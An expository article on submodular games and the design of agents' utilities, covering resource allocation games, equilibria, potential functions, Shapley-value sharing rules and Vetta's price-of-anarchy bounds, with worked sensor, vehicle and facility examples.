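# Submodular games and the design of agents' utilities

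## What is a submodular game, and what does it mean to design utilities?

In a submodular game, several agents each choose an action, and the value to the whole group shows diminishing returns, meaning that each further contribution adds less the more the others already contribute. Sensors that monitor a building are one example, since a fifth camera in a corridor adds very little compared with the first. Other examples are vehicles that divide targets among themselves and servers that store copies of popular files.

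Game theorists mostly take the players' aims as fixed and ask how the players will behave. In utility design, an engineer chooses what each agent tries to maximise, and wants the group to do well even though each agent considers only its own utility. Paccagnan (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Distributed control and game design*, traces this approach to papers from 2007 that proposed using game theory to build multi-agent systems, where earlier work had used it to describe existing ones.

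### Agents, allocations and equilibria

In a game with n agents, each agent i picks one action, a_i, from its own list of possible actions. The list of everyone's picks, a = (a_1, …, a_n), is called an allocation. The welfare W(a) measures how well the group is doing, and the designer wants it to be high. Each agent i tries to maximise its own utility, U_i(a), and an action that raises this utility may lower the welfare.

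A pure Nash equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent can raise its own utility by changing only its own action. In symbols, U_i(a) ≥ U_i(a_i′, a_−i) for every agent i and every alternative action a_i′, where a_−i stands for the actions of all the other agents. "Pure" means that no agent randomises. The inequality is weak, so an agent may have another action that is equally good, and many of the worst-case examples in this field depend on such ties. The definition covers only changes by a single agent, so an allocation can be an equilibrium even if two agents could both gain by changing their actions together.

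Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium because some player always wants to switch. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) notes that a broad family of games with submodular welfare includes some without a pure equilibrium, so diminishing returns alone do not guarantee one. Resource allocation games, the main model in utility design, always have at least one.

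### Diminishing returns

Three sensors monitor a hall divided into eight equal cells. Sensor A sees cells 1 to 4, sensor B sees cells 3 to 6, and sensor C sees cells 5 to 8. The value V(S) is the number of cells that a set S of sensors covers. If only A is running, switching on C adds four cells. If A and B are both running, they already cover six cells, and C adds only two.

Two properties of V matter here. A function of sets is monotone if a larger set never has a lower value: V(S) ≤ V(T) whenever T contains S. It is submodular if an extra element adds at least as much to a smaller set as to a larger one:

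V(S ∪ {u}) − V(S) ≥ V(T ∪ {u}) − V(T)

whenever T contains S and u lies outside T. *The power of mediators* (2025), a study of games in which agents have private information, applies exactly these two conditions to welfare as a function of the set of actions that the agents choose. A submodular game, in the sense used here, is a game whose welfare function passes the second test.

Submodularity and monotonicity do not imply each other. Suppose that running a sensor reduces welfare by the value of three cells. Adding C then lowers welfare by one if A and B are already running, but raises it by one if only A is, so the function is still submodular but no longer monotone. Some tasks show the opposite of diminishing returns. If it takes two sensors to locate an object, one sensor alone is worth nothing, and the welfare function is supermodular.

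The phrase "submodular game" has two other meanings. In cooperative game theory, players share a joint cost and the problem is how to divide it fairly. *An Efficient Characterization of Submodular Spanning Tree Games* (2019) uses the term for games in which the cost of serving a group is a submodular function of the group. Economists apply the word to each player's own payoff. In their submodular games, a higher action by one player makes the other prefer a lower one, a pattern called "strategic substitutes". *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) uses the term this way for two-player games. In utility design, "submodular" describes the welfare of the group, regardless of the form of the individual utilities.

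### Resource allocation games

Most of the exact results concern a model in which diminishing returns take a particularly simple form. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) describe this model in the first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, and Paccagnan and Marden (2018) apply it to submodular problems in the second part.

There is a finite set of resources, and resource r has a value v_r of zero or more. An agent's action is a set of resources, which it picks from its own menu of permitted sets. Let |a|_r be the number of agents that pick resource r in allocation a. Welfare and utilities are then

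W(a) = Σ v_r · w(|a|_r), summed over all resources r,

U_i(a) = Σ v_r · f(|a|_r), summed over the resources r that agent i has picked.

The welfare basis w gives the welfare w(j) that a resource of value 1 yields when j agents use it, with w(0) = 0. The utility rule f gives the credit f(j) that each of those j agents receives. The resource values and w are given, and the designer chooses only f.

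If w never decreases and its increments never grow, so that w(j+1) − w(j) ≤ w(j) − w(j−1), then W is monotone and submodular. To see why, treat each agent-resource pair as a separate element. A new user on a resource r that already has k users adds v_r · (w(k+1) − w(k)) to the welfare. Enlarging the set of pairs never lowers k, and the amount added never grows as k increases.

Scaling f by a positive constant changes no agent's preferences, so we can set f(1) = 1 without loss of generality, and the same goes for w(1) = 1. This requires f(1) to be positive. If it were zero or negative, an agent alone with a valuable resource could be content to leave it unused, and no guarantee would hold. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that giving different agents different rules does not improve the worst case in their model.

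Two choices of w are common. In a coverage game, w(j) = 1 for every j ≥ 1, so a resource counts once no matter how many agents pick it. The sensors in the hall play a coverage game in which the cells are the resources.

The other choice comes from the vehicle-target assignment problem. Each vehicle that goes to a target succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the target yields its value v if at least one of them succeeds. If j vehicles go to the target, they all fail with probability (1−p)^j, so the expected welfare from the target is v(1 − (1−p)^j). With p = 1/2 and v = 1, the expected welfare is 0.5 with one vehicle, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three. At p = 1 a single vehicle is sure to succeed, and the problem becomes the coverage problem.

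Designers can start from standard utilities such as marginal contribution and equal share. The marginal-contribution utility gives an agent the welfare that the group would lose if that agent took no part, so f(j) = w(j) − w(j−1). In the vehicle example with p = 1/2, an agent alone at a target receives 0.5, each of two agents receives 0.25, and each of three receives 0.125. The equal-share utility splits the welfare of each resource evenly among its users, so f(j) = w(j)/j, and the corresponding figures are 0.5, 0.375 and about 0.29. Paccagnan and Marden note that equal share is the only rule under which the agents' utilities always add up to W. Under marginal contributions the total is usually less than W, and in a coverage game two agents on the same resource both receive nothing for it.

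A designer could also give every agent W itself as its utility, which is called the common-interest utility. Each agent then wants exactly what the designer wants. This utility does not fit the formula for U_i above, because it depends on resources the agent has not picked. Paccagnan and colleagues also found that utilities that do not reproduce W can have considerably better guarantees.

### A game with two agents

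The choice of utilities matters even in a very small coverage game. There are two resources, x and y, each worth 1. Agent 1 must take x or y. Agent 2 can take x or nothing. The best allocation sends agent 1 to y and agent 2 to x, for a welfare of 2, and every other allocation has a welfare of 1. The game is adapted from an example that Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) used in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* to study players who care about one another.

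| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Welfare | Marginal-contribution utilities | Stable? | Equal-share utilities | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | x | 2 | 1 and 1 | yes | 1 and 1 | yes |
| x | nothing | 1 | 1 and 0 | yes | 1 and 0 | no |
| x | x | 1 | 0 and 0 | no | ½ and ½ | no |
| y | nothing | 1 | 1 and 0 | no | 1 and 0 | no |

In the second row, agent 1 has chosen x. Under the marginal-contribution rule, it receives 1 there and would receive 1 at y, so it has no reason to move. Agent 2 would add nothing to the welfare by joining agent 1 on x, so it would receive nothing and stays out. Neither agent can gain by changing its choice, but the allocation achieves only half of the possible welfare. Under the equal-share rule, agent 2 would receive ½ for joining, so it joins. Agent 1 then receives only ½ at x and moves to y, which gives the best allocation.

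The rule affects this game only through f(2), the credit for sharing a resource with one other agent. If f(2) is zero or less, agent 2 has no reason to join agent 1, and the bad allocation in the second row is stable. If f(2) is 1 or more, agent 1 has no reason to leave a shared x, and the third row becomes stable. For any value in between, the best allocation is the only equilibrium. The rule therefore works best here when it gives a redundant agent more credit than its contribution to the welfare, which is zero.

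### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

A game can have several equilibria, and the designer usually cannot tell which one the agents will reach. A cautious designer therefore uses the price of anarchy, which is the welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In the two-agent game with marginal-contribution utilities, the price of anarchy is 1/2 and the price of stability is 1. With equal-share utilities, both are 1.

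This does not make the equal-share rule perfect. Lower the value of y from 1 to ½ and leave everything else as it was. When both agents are on x, agent 1 receives ½, and it would receive ½ at y too, so it may stay. The welfare is then 1 when it could be 1½, a ratio of 2/3. A rule that does well in one game can do worse in the next, and for this reason the literature states the price of anarchy for a class of games. Paccagnan and Marden fix the welfare basis w, the rule f and a maximum number of agents n, and then take the lowest ratio over every possible set of resources, every list of values and every set of menus:

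PoA(f, w, n) = the infimum, over all such games, of (lowest W at an equilibrium) / (highest W).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A value of 0.6 would mean that every equilibrium of every game in the class achieves at least 60% of the best possible welfare for that game. The same guarantee applies to any procedure that finds an equilibrium. The measure is pessimistic because one contrived game can lower it for the whole class, so typical performance may be much better.

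Many authors invert the ratio, so a price of anarchy of 2 in Chen and colleagues is 1/2 here.

The price of stability is a weaker guarantee because it applies to only one equilibrium. Roughgarden (2014), in the Stanford course notes *Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory*, argues that it makes most sense when a third party can propose a starting point, such as default software settings that users have no incentive to change. It may therefore matter to a designer who can start the agents in a good equilibrium, but a designer who leaves them to reach an equilibrium on their own needs the price of anarchy.

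### Why assign utilities instead of computing the optimum?

A designer who knows W could, in principle, compute the best allocation and tell each agent what to do. One obstacle is the amount of computation this can require. Thirty agents with ten possible actions each have 10^30 possible allocations, too many to check one by one. The problem is also NP-hard, because it includes as a special case maximum coverage, the NP-hard task of choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as much as possible. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

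This argument is weaker than it may seem, because a central computer can settle for a good allocation instead of the best one. For maximum coverage, the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the set that adds the most coverage, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum. Paccagnan notes that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P = NP. Using game theory does not remove this limit, and finding an equilibrium can itself be computationally hard.

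The stronger reasons concern information. The agents may be spread over a wide area and too numerous to report everything to one place, and some of what they know may be private. Communication links can also fail. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) considers agents that can no longer observe one another because communication fails or an adversary jams the signal. Under a utility rule, an agent needs to know only the values of the resources available to it and how many others are using them.

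The designer may also lack information. Paccagnan and colleagues assume that the designer does not know how many agents there will be, which resources they will find or what each agent will be able to do, and knows only the possible forms of the welfare function. An optimal plan is impossible because there is no definite problem yet to solve. But the designer can give vehicles a rule such as "a target with two vehicles on it is worth this much to each" before anyone has seen the targets, and the price of anarchy holds for whatever targets they meet.

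The designer first chooses the utilities, then an algorithm that the agents use to look for an equilibrium. The simplest is best-response dynamics, in which the agents take turns switching to their best action given what the others are doing. Game theorists have studied many such algorithms, most of which need no central coordinator, and a designer can use an existing one. Because the price of anarchy concerns equilibria, regardless of how the agents reach them, the same guarantee applies to all of these algorithms, provided that the agents do reach an equilibrium.

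### How utility design differs from mechanism design

Mechanism design, an older and larger field, also sets up games to lead to good outcomes, but its players already have their own preferences. In Roughgarden's basic example, a seller has one item and each bidder has a private valuation, the most they would pay for it. A bidder who wins at price q gains their valuation minus q. The seller can choose who wins and what the winner pays, but cannot change the valuations and does not know them. Much of mechanism design is therefore about getting players to reveal this information. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid their true valuation.

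Roughgarden opens the course with an example of this kind of design failing. At the 2012 Olympics, several badminton teams tried to lose their group-stage matches because losing was likely to give them an easier path to a medal. The organisers could have written a better tournament format, but they could not have made the teams want something other than medals.

In utility design, the designer chooses the agents' preferences. Paccagnan describes the agents as programmable machines and stresses that they are not competitors; the game is only a way to distribute the work. This removes several of the constraints that shape mechanism design. The designer already knows the agents' preferences, so there is no need to induce agents to report them truthfully. No money changes hands, so the utilities need not add up to the welfare or to any budget. An agent can receive credit for a contribution it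 did not make, as agent 2 does under the equal-share rule.

A designer is free to choose utilities only for agents it controls. Paccagnan contrasts a swarm of drones on a rescue mission with the drivers of a ride-hailing platform. The drones will maximise whatever utility the designer programs into them, but the drivers will wait where they expect to earn the most, even if the platform wants them to cover the whole city.

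Some problems lie between these two. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar et al., 2026) studies a platform that pays creators for contributions with diminishing returns. Each creator's utility is the payment minus a private cost of taking part. The platform chooses the payment but never learns the cost. It collects no bids and cannot order anyone to take part.

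## Why do these games have pure equilibria?

In matching pennies, two players, whom Endriss (2024) calls Rowena and Colin in *Congestion Games*, each put down a coin showing heads or tails. Rowena wins 1 from Colin if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. This game has no pure equilibrium, because in every allocation the loser would do better by turning their coin over. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, which here they can do by tossing their coins. His theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, and game theorists are still looking for conditions that do. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, derives several new ones from the structure of the players' best responses.

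The price of anarchy, as defined above, covers only pure equilibria. A designer can't use it to evaluate a game that has none, so the first step is to show that these games have pure equilibria.

### Potential games

A potential game is a game in which one function φ of the allocation, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the utility of any agent that changes its action. In symbols,

U_i(a_i′, a_−i) − U_i(a_i, a_−i) = φ(a_i′, a_−i) − φ(a_i, a_−i)

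for every agent i, every two actions a_i and a_i′, and every choice a_−i by the others.

Every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium, a result that Endriss credits to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley (1996). A finite game has finitely many allocations, so φ reaches its maximum at one of them, say a*. If an agent could raise its utility at a* by switching to another action, φ would rise by the same amount, above its maximum, which is impossible. So no agent can gain by switching, and a* is an equilibrium.

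The same reasoning applies to any allocation from which no single switch raises φ, even if φ is higher at another allocation. A potential game can therefore have several equilibria, some much worse than others. Agents who keep making improving switches, one at a time, must therefore also eventually stop at an equilibrium, though this may take very many moves.

Matching pennies has no potential. If both coins start on heads, Colin gains 2 by turning his to tails, Rowena then gains 2 by turning hers to tails, Colin gains 2 by going back to heads, and Rowena gains 2 by following him. These four moves would raise a potential by 8, but they return the coins to their starting position, where the potential must have its original value.

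A single game can still have a pure equilibrium without a potential. Suppose Rowena and Colin may also leave the table, and a player who stays alone pays a fine of 1. Both leaving is then an equilibrium, since neither wants to come back alone. The four-move cycle remains, so the game has no potential.

### Common-interest and marginal-contribution utilities

If every agent's utility is W, the game is a potential game with φ = W, because the two sides of the definition are the same expression. The marginal-contribution utility has the same potential. Write W(∅, a_−i) for the welfare when agent i takes no part and the others act as before. Then

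U_i(a) = W(a) − W(∅, a_−i).

When agent i switches from a_i to a_i′, the second term stays the same because it depends only on what the others do, so U_i changes by W(a_i′, a_−i) − W(a_i, a_−i), exactly the change in welfare. Marden and Wierman, in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, call U_i the "wonderful life utility" and point out that the second term could use any fixed action instead of taking no part.

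Common-interest and marginal-contribution utilities thus give each agent the same incentives. The utility values differ, but an agent gains or loses the same amount from any switch, so the best responses, equilibria and price of anarchy are the same. For example, in the two-agent coverage game above, the bad allocation, with agent 1 on x and agent 2 on nothing, is also stable if both agents receive W, because the welfare stays at 1 if either agent 1 moves to y or agent 2 joins x. An agent needs to know everyone's choices to compute W, but in a resource allocation game it can compute its marginal contribution from local information.

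Because W is the potential, the allocation with the highest welfare is always an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, gave a condition for pure equilibria in games with submodular welfare that rests on the same fact. In his utility systems, each agent's utility is at least its marginal contribution. He calls a system basic if the two are always equal, and every basic system has a pure equilibrium because W is its potential. If utilities can exceed marginal contributions, a game with submodular welfare may have no pure equilibrium, as in one of the Voronoi games below.

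### Rosenthal's potential

Resource allocation games have a potential whichever utility rule f the designer picks. They are congestion games, meaning that what an agent gets from a resource depends only on the resource and the number of agents using it. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, introduced this class and its potential. In the notation used here, it is

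φ(a) = Σ v_r · (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(|a|_r)), summed over all resources r,

where an unused resource adds nothing.

Suppose the users of a resource arrive one at a time, and the j-th to arrive adds v_r · f(j) to the potential φ. An agent that leaves a resource with j users loses v_r · f(j), and the resource's sum loses its last term, which is also v_r · f(j). If the agent joins a resource that already has k users, it gains v_r · f(k+1), and that resource's sum grows by the same amount. The resources it keeps have the same number of users as before, so the change in its utility equals the change in φ.

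In one example, three vehicles, each with a success probability of 1/2, can go to target s, worth 24, or target t, worth 16. Under the equal-share rule, a vehicle at s receives 12 if it is alone, 9 if there are two and 7 if there are three. A vehicle alone at t receives 8. With all three at s, the potential is 12 + 9 + 7 = 28. If one vehicle moves to t, its utility rises by 1, from 7 to 8, and the potential also rises by 1, to 12 + 9 + 8 = 29. The potential is not the same as the welfare, which rises by 5, from 21 to 26.

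The potential and the welfare can even move in opposite directions. If the value of t is lowered to 12, and two vehicles start at s and one at t, the vehicle at t receives 6. It would receive 7 at s, so it moves. The potential rises from 27 to 28, but the welfare falls from 24 to 21. The only equilibrium of this game has all three vehicles at s, although the best allocation has one of them at t.

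Under the marginal-contribution rule this cannot happen. The sum f(1) + … + f(j) is (w(1) − w(0)) + (w(2) − w(1)) + … + (w(j) − w(j−1)), which reduces to w(j) because w(0) = 0, so Rosenthal's potential becomes W itself. The choice of f thus determines which function increases when an agent improves its own utility, and the designer must choose f so that every local maximum of that function has high welfare.

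This argument does not rely on submodularity. The rule f can rise, fall or be negative, and the welfare basis w appears in the potential only if the designer builds f from it. Paccagnan and Marden use the same argument for supermodular problems. The argument assumes that every user of a resource observes the same number of users, and a pure equilibrium may not exist when agents cannot see one another.

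Diminishing returns matter for the quality of the equilibria. Suppose w(j) = j², so two agents on a resource produce four times as much as one. Each of twenty agents can take its own private resource or a common one, and every resource is worth 1. If all agents are on their private resources, an agent that moves alone to the common one still receives f(1), so no agent has a reason to move. The welfare is 20, but it would be 400 if they all moved. No choice of f can prevent this, because both payoffs are f(1). Paccagnan and Marden show that for this kind of welfare the best possible price of anarchy is n/w(n), which is 5% here.

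### When agents are not interchangeable

So far, the welfare from a resource has depended only on how many agents use it. If it also depends on which agents use it, for example because one sensor is better than another, some natural rules no longer guarantee a pure equilibrium.

Marden and Wierman show this for the equal split with a two-agent example. Their welfare function is not submodular, but changing two of its numbers makes it monotone and submodular, and there is still no pure equilibrium under the equal split. In the changed example, each agent chooses resource x or resource y. Resource x yields 6 with agent 1 alone, 2 with agent 2 alone and 6 with both. Resource y yields 5 with agent 1 alone, 1 with agent 2 alone and 6 with both.

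| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Welfare | Equal split | Who gains by moving? | Marginal contributions | Stable under marginal contributions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 6 | 3 and 3 | agent 1, to y, for 5 | 4 and 0 | no |
| y | x | 7 | 5 and 2 | agent 2, to y, for 3 | 5 and 2 | yes |
| y | y | 6 | 3 and 3 | agent 1, to x, for 6 | 5 and 1 | no |
| x | y | 7 | 6 and 1 | agent 2, to x, for 3 | 6 and 1 | yes |

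With the equal split, the weaker agent 2 always wants to join agent 1 and take half of what is mostly agent 1's contribution, while agent 1 always wants to get away. As in matching pennies, there is therefore no pure equilibrium. If each agent's utility is instead its marginal contribution, the game has two pure equilibria, both with the highest possible welfare.

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, worked out exactly which sharing rules guarantee a pure equilibrium. In their model, a resource used by a set S of agents yields W(S), and the rule credits each agent i in S with f(i, S). Their answer uses the Shapley value, a classic way of dividing a joint result. If the agents in S arrive at the resource one by one and each is credited with what it adds on arrival, an agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all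 possible orders of arrival. At x, agent 1 adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. Agent 2 adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 1.

The Shapley value can also be computed by writing the welfare function as a sum of amounts q_T, one for each group T of agents, where q_T counts only when the whole group is present. Every welfare function can be written this way. At x, the amount is 6 for agent 1, 2 for agent 2, and −2 for the pair, because together they yield 6 rather than 8. The Shapley value splits each q_T equally among the members of T, which again gives agent 1 6 − 1 = 5 and agent 2 2 − 1 = 1. A weighted Shapley value splits q_T in proportion to fixed positive weights, one for each agent. A generalised weighted Shapley value also puts the agents into ranked priority classes, and splits q_T only among the members of T who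 belong to the highest class represented in T.

The theorem holds for any fixed set of welfare functions for the resources. A sharing rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game built from them, whatever the resources and the agents' menus of actions, if and only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley value of some welfare function W′. The weights and priorities must be the same for all resources. W′ is the total that the rule hands out, W′(S) = Σ f(i, S), summed over the agents i in S. It equals the true welfare W if the credits must add up to W, but otherwise it can differ.

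The equal split fails this test at x. It distributes exactly W, so to pass it would have to be a generalised weighted Shapley value of W. Any such value gives agent 1 between 4 and 6 and agent 2 between 0 and 2, depending on how the −2 is divided between them, but the equal split gives them 3 each.

When agents are interchangeable, every rule f passes the test. A rule that gives each of j agents f(j) splits a total of j · f(j) equally, and the Shapley value is also an equal split when agents are interchangeable. The theorem is therefore consistent with Rosenthal's result that every f guarantees a pure equilibrium. It restricts a designer only when the welfare or the credits depend on who the agents are. For example, dividing the welfare in proportion to fixed personal weights does not guarantee an equilibrium, even when the agents' contributions are interchangeable.

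Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also restate the condition in terms of marginal contributions. A rule is safe if and only if it is a generalised weighted marginal contribution to some function W″, usually different from W and W′. For the Shapley value, we get W″ by dividing each q_T by the size of T. At x this changes the pair's −2 to −1, so W″ is 7 with both agents present. Their marginal contributions to W″ are then 7 − 2 = 5 and 7 − 6 = 1, which are the Shapley values from before. The sum of W″ over the resources is also the potential of the game.

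All the safe rules thus produce potential games, in a slightly broader sense than usual. With unequal weights, an agent's utility changes by its own fixed multiple of the change in potential, and with priority classes the potential is a list of numbers, one for each class. It is surprising that the safe rules produce only potential games, because a game can have a pure equilibrium without being one, as the pennies game with the option to leave showed. But a designer who wants to guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game needs a rule that produces potential games.

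The proof constructs a game without an equilibrium for every rule outside the family. Agents respond only to their credits, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues can treat the total credit as if it were the welfare. They then derive the necessary conditions one at a time. A rule that guarantees an equilibrium must credit only the agents that contribute, as if the other agents were absent. It must also divide each group's amount q_T separately and use consistent weights across the groups.

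Within the family, Shapley values distribute exactly the welfare, but they take more computation than marginal contributions. With 30 agents on a resource, calculating one agent's Shapley value directly requires 2^29 marginal contributions, more than 500 million, and each marginal contribution requires only two evaluations of W. Distributing exactly the welfare can also reduce efficiency. For at least one submodular welfare function, every choice of weights for the agents leaves some game whose best equilibrium reaches only half of the optimum. The best equilibrium under plain marginal contributions is always optimal.

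The theorem concerns utility designs that must work in every game, so a designer who knows more about the agents' menus may have other options. Marden and Wierman give three conditions that are enough for a pure equilibrium when each agent picks a single resource. First, the agents have a fixed order of strength, and a stronger agent never receives less than a weaker one on a resource they share. Second, a stronger agent never gains when a weaker one joins it. Third, the weaker agent's utility, as a fraction of the stronger one's, is at least as high when each has a resource to itself as when they share one. Under these conditions, if the agents choose one at a time, strongest first, none can later gain by changing its choice. The 2014 paper leaves open how much freedom the menus must have before the theorem applies.

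### Voronoi games

A pure equilibrium may not exist when the designer does not choose the utilities, as in Voronoi games. Dürr and Nguyen (2007), in *Nash equilibria in Voronoi games on graphs*, study players who each open a shop at a vertex of a network. Every vertex is also a customer, who goes to the nearest shop or, in a tie, is split equally among the nearest shops. A player's payoff is its number of customers.

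Dürr and Nguyen give a network of nine vertices on which two players have no pure equilibrium. Wherever one player is, the other can choose a vertex that attracts at least 5 of the 9 customers. The payoffs always add up to 9, so in every allocation at least one player gets 4.5 or less and can do better by moving.

The welfare in this game can be submodular. If welfare is the number of customers served, a single shop serves the whole network and further shops add nothing. With two players, each player's marginal contribution is therefore zero. Their payoffs are at least zero and sum to the welfare, but they do not equal the marginal contributions, so the game is not a basic utility system. It is not a congestion game either, because a player can lose a customer when a rival opens closer to that customer, regardless of the total number of shops.

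Vetta's facility location game looks similar but always has a pure equilibrium. Suppliers charge the markets they serve, and competition from the next-best supplier limits the price. Each supplier's profit therefore equals its marginal contribution, the value it adds for the whole group. In a later version of their paper, Dürr and Nguyen describe these payments as the fundamental difference between the two games.

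In Voronoi games, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be hard. For a fixed number of players k, a computer can check all n^k allocations on a network of n vertices in polynomial time. If k is part of the input, the question is NP-complete. The proof encodes the NP-complete problem of deciding whether 3m numbers can be divided into m groups of three with equal sums. In one part of the network, each vertex stands for a possible group of three, and the other part is a weighted copy of the nine-vertex network. There are m + 1 players. An equilibrium exists only if the numbers can be divided into equal groups, in which case m players choose the vertices for those groups and the last player has the nine vertices to itself.

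## How bad can the worst equilibrium be?

In the two-agent coverage game above, marginal-contribution utilities allow an equilibrium with only half of the maximum welfare. Vetta proved in 2002 that no equilibrium has less than half in a game with monotone submodular welfare if the utilities satisfy two conditions.

### Vetta's two conditions

Each agent's utility must be at least its marginal contribution, and the utilities must add up to at most the welfare:

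U_i(a) ≥ W(a) − W(∅, a_−i) for every agent i,

Σ U_i(a) ≤ W(a), summed over all agents i.

Both conditions must hold in every allocation a, not only in equilibria. A game with submodular welfare that meets them is called a valid utility game. The first condition ensures that an agent who could add a lot to the welfare would gain at least that much by doing so. The second limits the utility agents can receive in an allocation with low welfare, because high utilities there might give them a reason to stay.

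In a resource allocation game with diminishing returns, marginal-contribution utilities meet both conditions, the first with equality. For the second, suppose the agents arrive one at a time. The amounts they add on arrival sum to W, and each agent adds at least its marginal contribution, which is what it would add if it arrived last. The marginal contributions therefore sum to at most W. Equal-share utilities also meet both conditions when agents are interchangeable. They sum to exactly W, and the share w(j)/j is at least the marginal contribution because it is the average of the first j increments of w, while the marginal contribution is the last and smallest of them. When agents are not interchangeable, an equal split can violate the first condition. In the earlier example with a stronger and a weaker agent, the stronger one contributes 4 when they share x but receives only 3.

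Common-interest utilities sum to n times the welfare, so they break the second condition. The guarantee still applies because they have the same equilibria as marginal contributions. It holds whenever some equivalent version of the utilities meets the conditions.

*Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) takes Vetta's theorem to mean that a designer can always find utilities that guarantee about half of the optimum, in a broader class of games than resource allocation.

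### Why every equilibrium reaches half of the optimum

Let a be an equilibrium and a* an allocation with the highest welfare. Let V(S) be the welfare of a set S of actions, so W(a) = V(a) if we treat a as a set. The proof also uses the set a ∪ a*, in which every agent takes its equilibrium action and its optimal action at once. The agents may be unable to do this, but V must be defined, monotone and submodular for such sets too. All sums are over the agents i.

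1. W(a) ≥ Σ U_i(a), because the utilities sum to at most the welfare.
2. Σ U_i(a) ≥ Σ U_i(a_i*, a_−i), because a is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by switching alone to its optimal action.
3. Σ U_i(a_i*, a_−i) ≥ Σ [V(a_−i ∪ {a_i*}) − V(a_−i)], because each utility is at least the agent's marginal contribution.
4. This sum is at least Σ [V(a ∪ {a_1*, …, a_i*}) − V(a ∪ {a_1*, …, a_(i−1)*})], because V is submodular. Here a_i* joins a larger set, so it adds no more than before. (If a_i* is already in a, it adds nothing here, and its term in step 3 is at least zero because V is monotone.)
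5. The last sum equals V(a ∪ a*) − V(a), because all the intermediate terms cancel.
6. V(a ∪ a*) − V(a) ≥ V(a*) − V(a), because V is monotone.

Together, these steps give W(a) ≥ W(a*) − W(a), or W(a) ≥ ½W(a*).

The two-agent game shows that no better constant is possible. In its bad equilibrium, with agent 1 on x and agent 2 on nothing, the welfare is 1, while the maximum is 2. Under marginal contributions, every expression in the six steps equals 1, so each step holds with equality.

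This equilibrium depends on ties, since either agent could switch without losing anything. But a small change removes the ties and leaves the ratio close to one half. The change lowers the value of y to 1 − ε and replaces agent 2's option of taking nothing with a private resource z worth ε. Agent 1 then strictly prefers x while agent 2 is on z, and agent 2 strictly prefers z while agent 1 is on x. The welfare is 1 + ε, while the best possible is 2 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the ratio is about 0.51.

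When agents' utilities are not their marginal contributions, the best allocation of a valid utility game may not be an equilibrium. *The power of mediators* cites an example in which even the best equilibrium reaches only half the optimum.

### A sharper bound when returns diminish slowly

The bound of one half allows for contributions that become worthless once others are present. If they always keep some of their value, the guarantee improves. The curvature c measures the largest share of its stand-alone value that an action can lose when everyone else's actions are already in place. In a resource allocation game with n agents,

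c = 1 − (w(n) − w(n−1)) / w(1).

Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2018), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, restate Vetta's sharper result that every equilibrium of a valid utility game with monotone submodular welfare reaches at least 1/(1+c) of the optimal welfare.

Only the last step of the proof needs to change. When the equilibrium actions are added to the optimal ones, each contributes at least 1 − c times its stand-alone value, and these stand-alone values sum to at least W(a). So V(a ∪ a*) is at least W(a*) + (1 − c)W(a), and the chain of inequalities now ends with W(a) ≥ W(a*) − cW(a). Actions that appear in both allocations need to be handled separately, but the result is the same.

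If c = 0, contributions add up, and every equilibrium is optimal. Coverage games with two or more agents have c = 1, so their guarantee stays at 50%. In the vehicle-target problem, c = 1 − (1−p)^(n−1), where p is the probability that a vehicle succeeds and n is the number of vehicles. With p = 1/2, the guarantee is 2/3 for two vehicles and about 57% for three, but barely above 50% for ten. With p = 0.1, it is still about 74% for five vehicles. The sharper bound therefore helps mainly when there are few agents or when each one contributes little.

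Liu and colleagues also let agents form groups that choose their actions jointly, so each group acts like one larger agent. The bound becomes 1/(1+c′), where c′ is the highest curvature among the groups. This is tighter than the bound without groups. If all agents have the same possible actions, only the size of the smallest group matters, and the guarantee improves as that group grows.

### Facility location

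Vetta applied the theorem to suppliers that compete for customers. Each supplier first chooses where to build a facility, then sets a separate price for each market, and each market buys from the supplier with the lowest price. The supplier with the lowest cost wins the market and can charge up to the second-lowest cost or what the customers are willing to pay, whichever is lower. The welfare from a market is what the service is worth to its customers minus the winner's cost.

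Suppose there are two markets, P and Q, and the service is worth 10 to each. Supplier 1 can build in the north or the south. Supplier 2 can build in the north or at a remote site.

| Site | Cost of serving P | Cost of serving Q |
|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 10 |
| South | 10 | 4 |
| Remote | 8 | 9 |

If supplier 1 builds in the north and supplier 2 at the remote site, supplier 1 wins P. It charges 8, because supplier 2 could not profitably charge less, and earns 6. Supplier 2 wins Q, charges 10 and earns 1. Welfare is 8 + 1 = 9. Without supplier 1 it would be 3, and without supplier 2 it would be 8, so each supplier's profit equals its marginal contribution. The profits sum to only 7 because customers in P keep a gain of 2, which the second condition permits.

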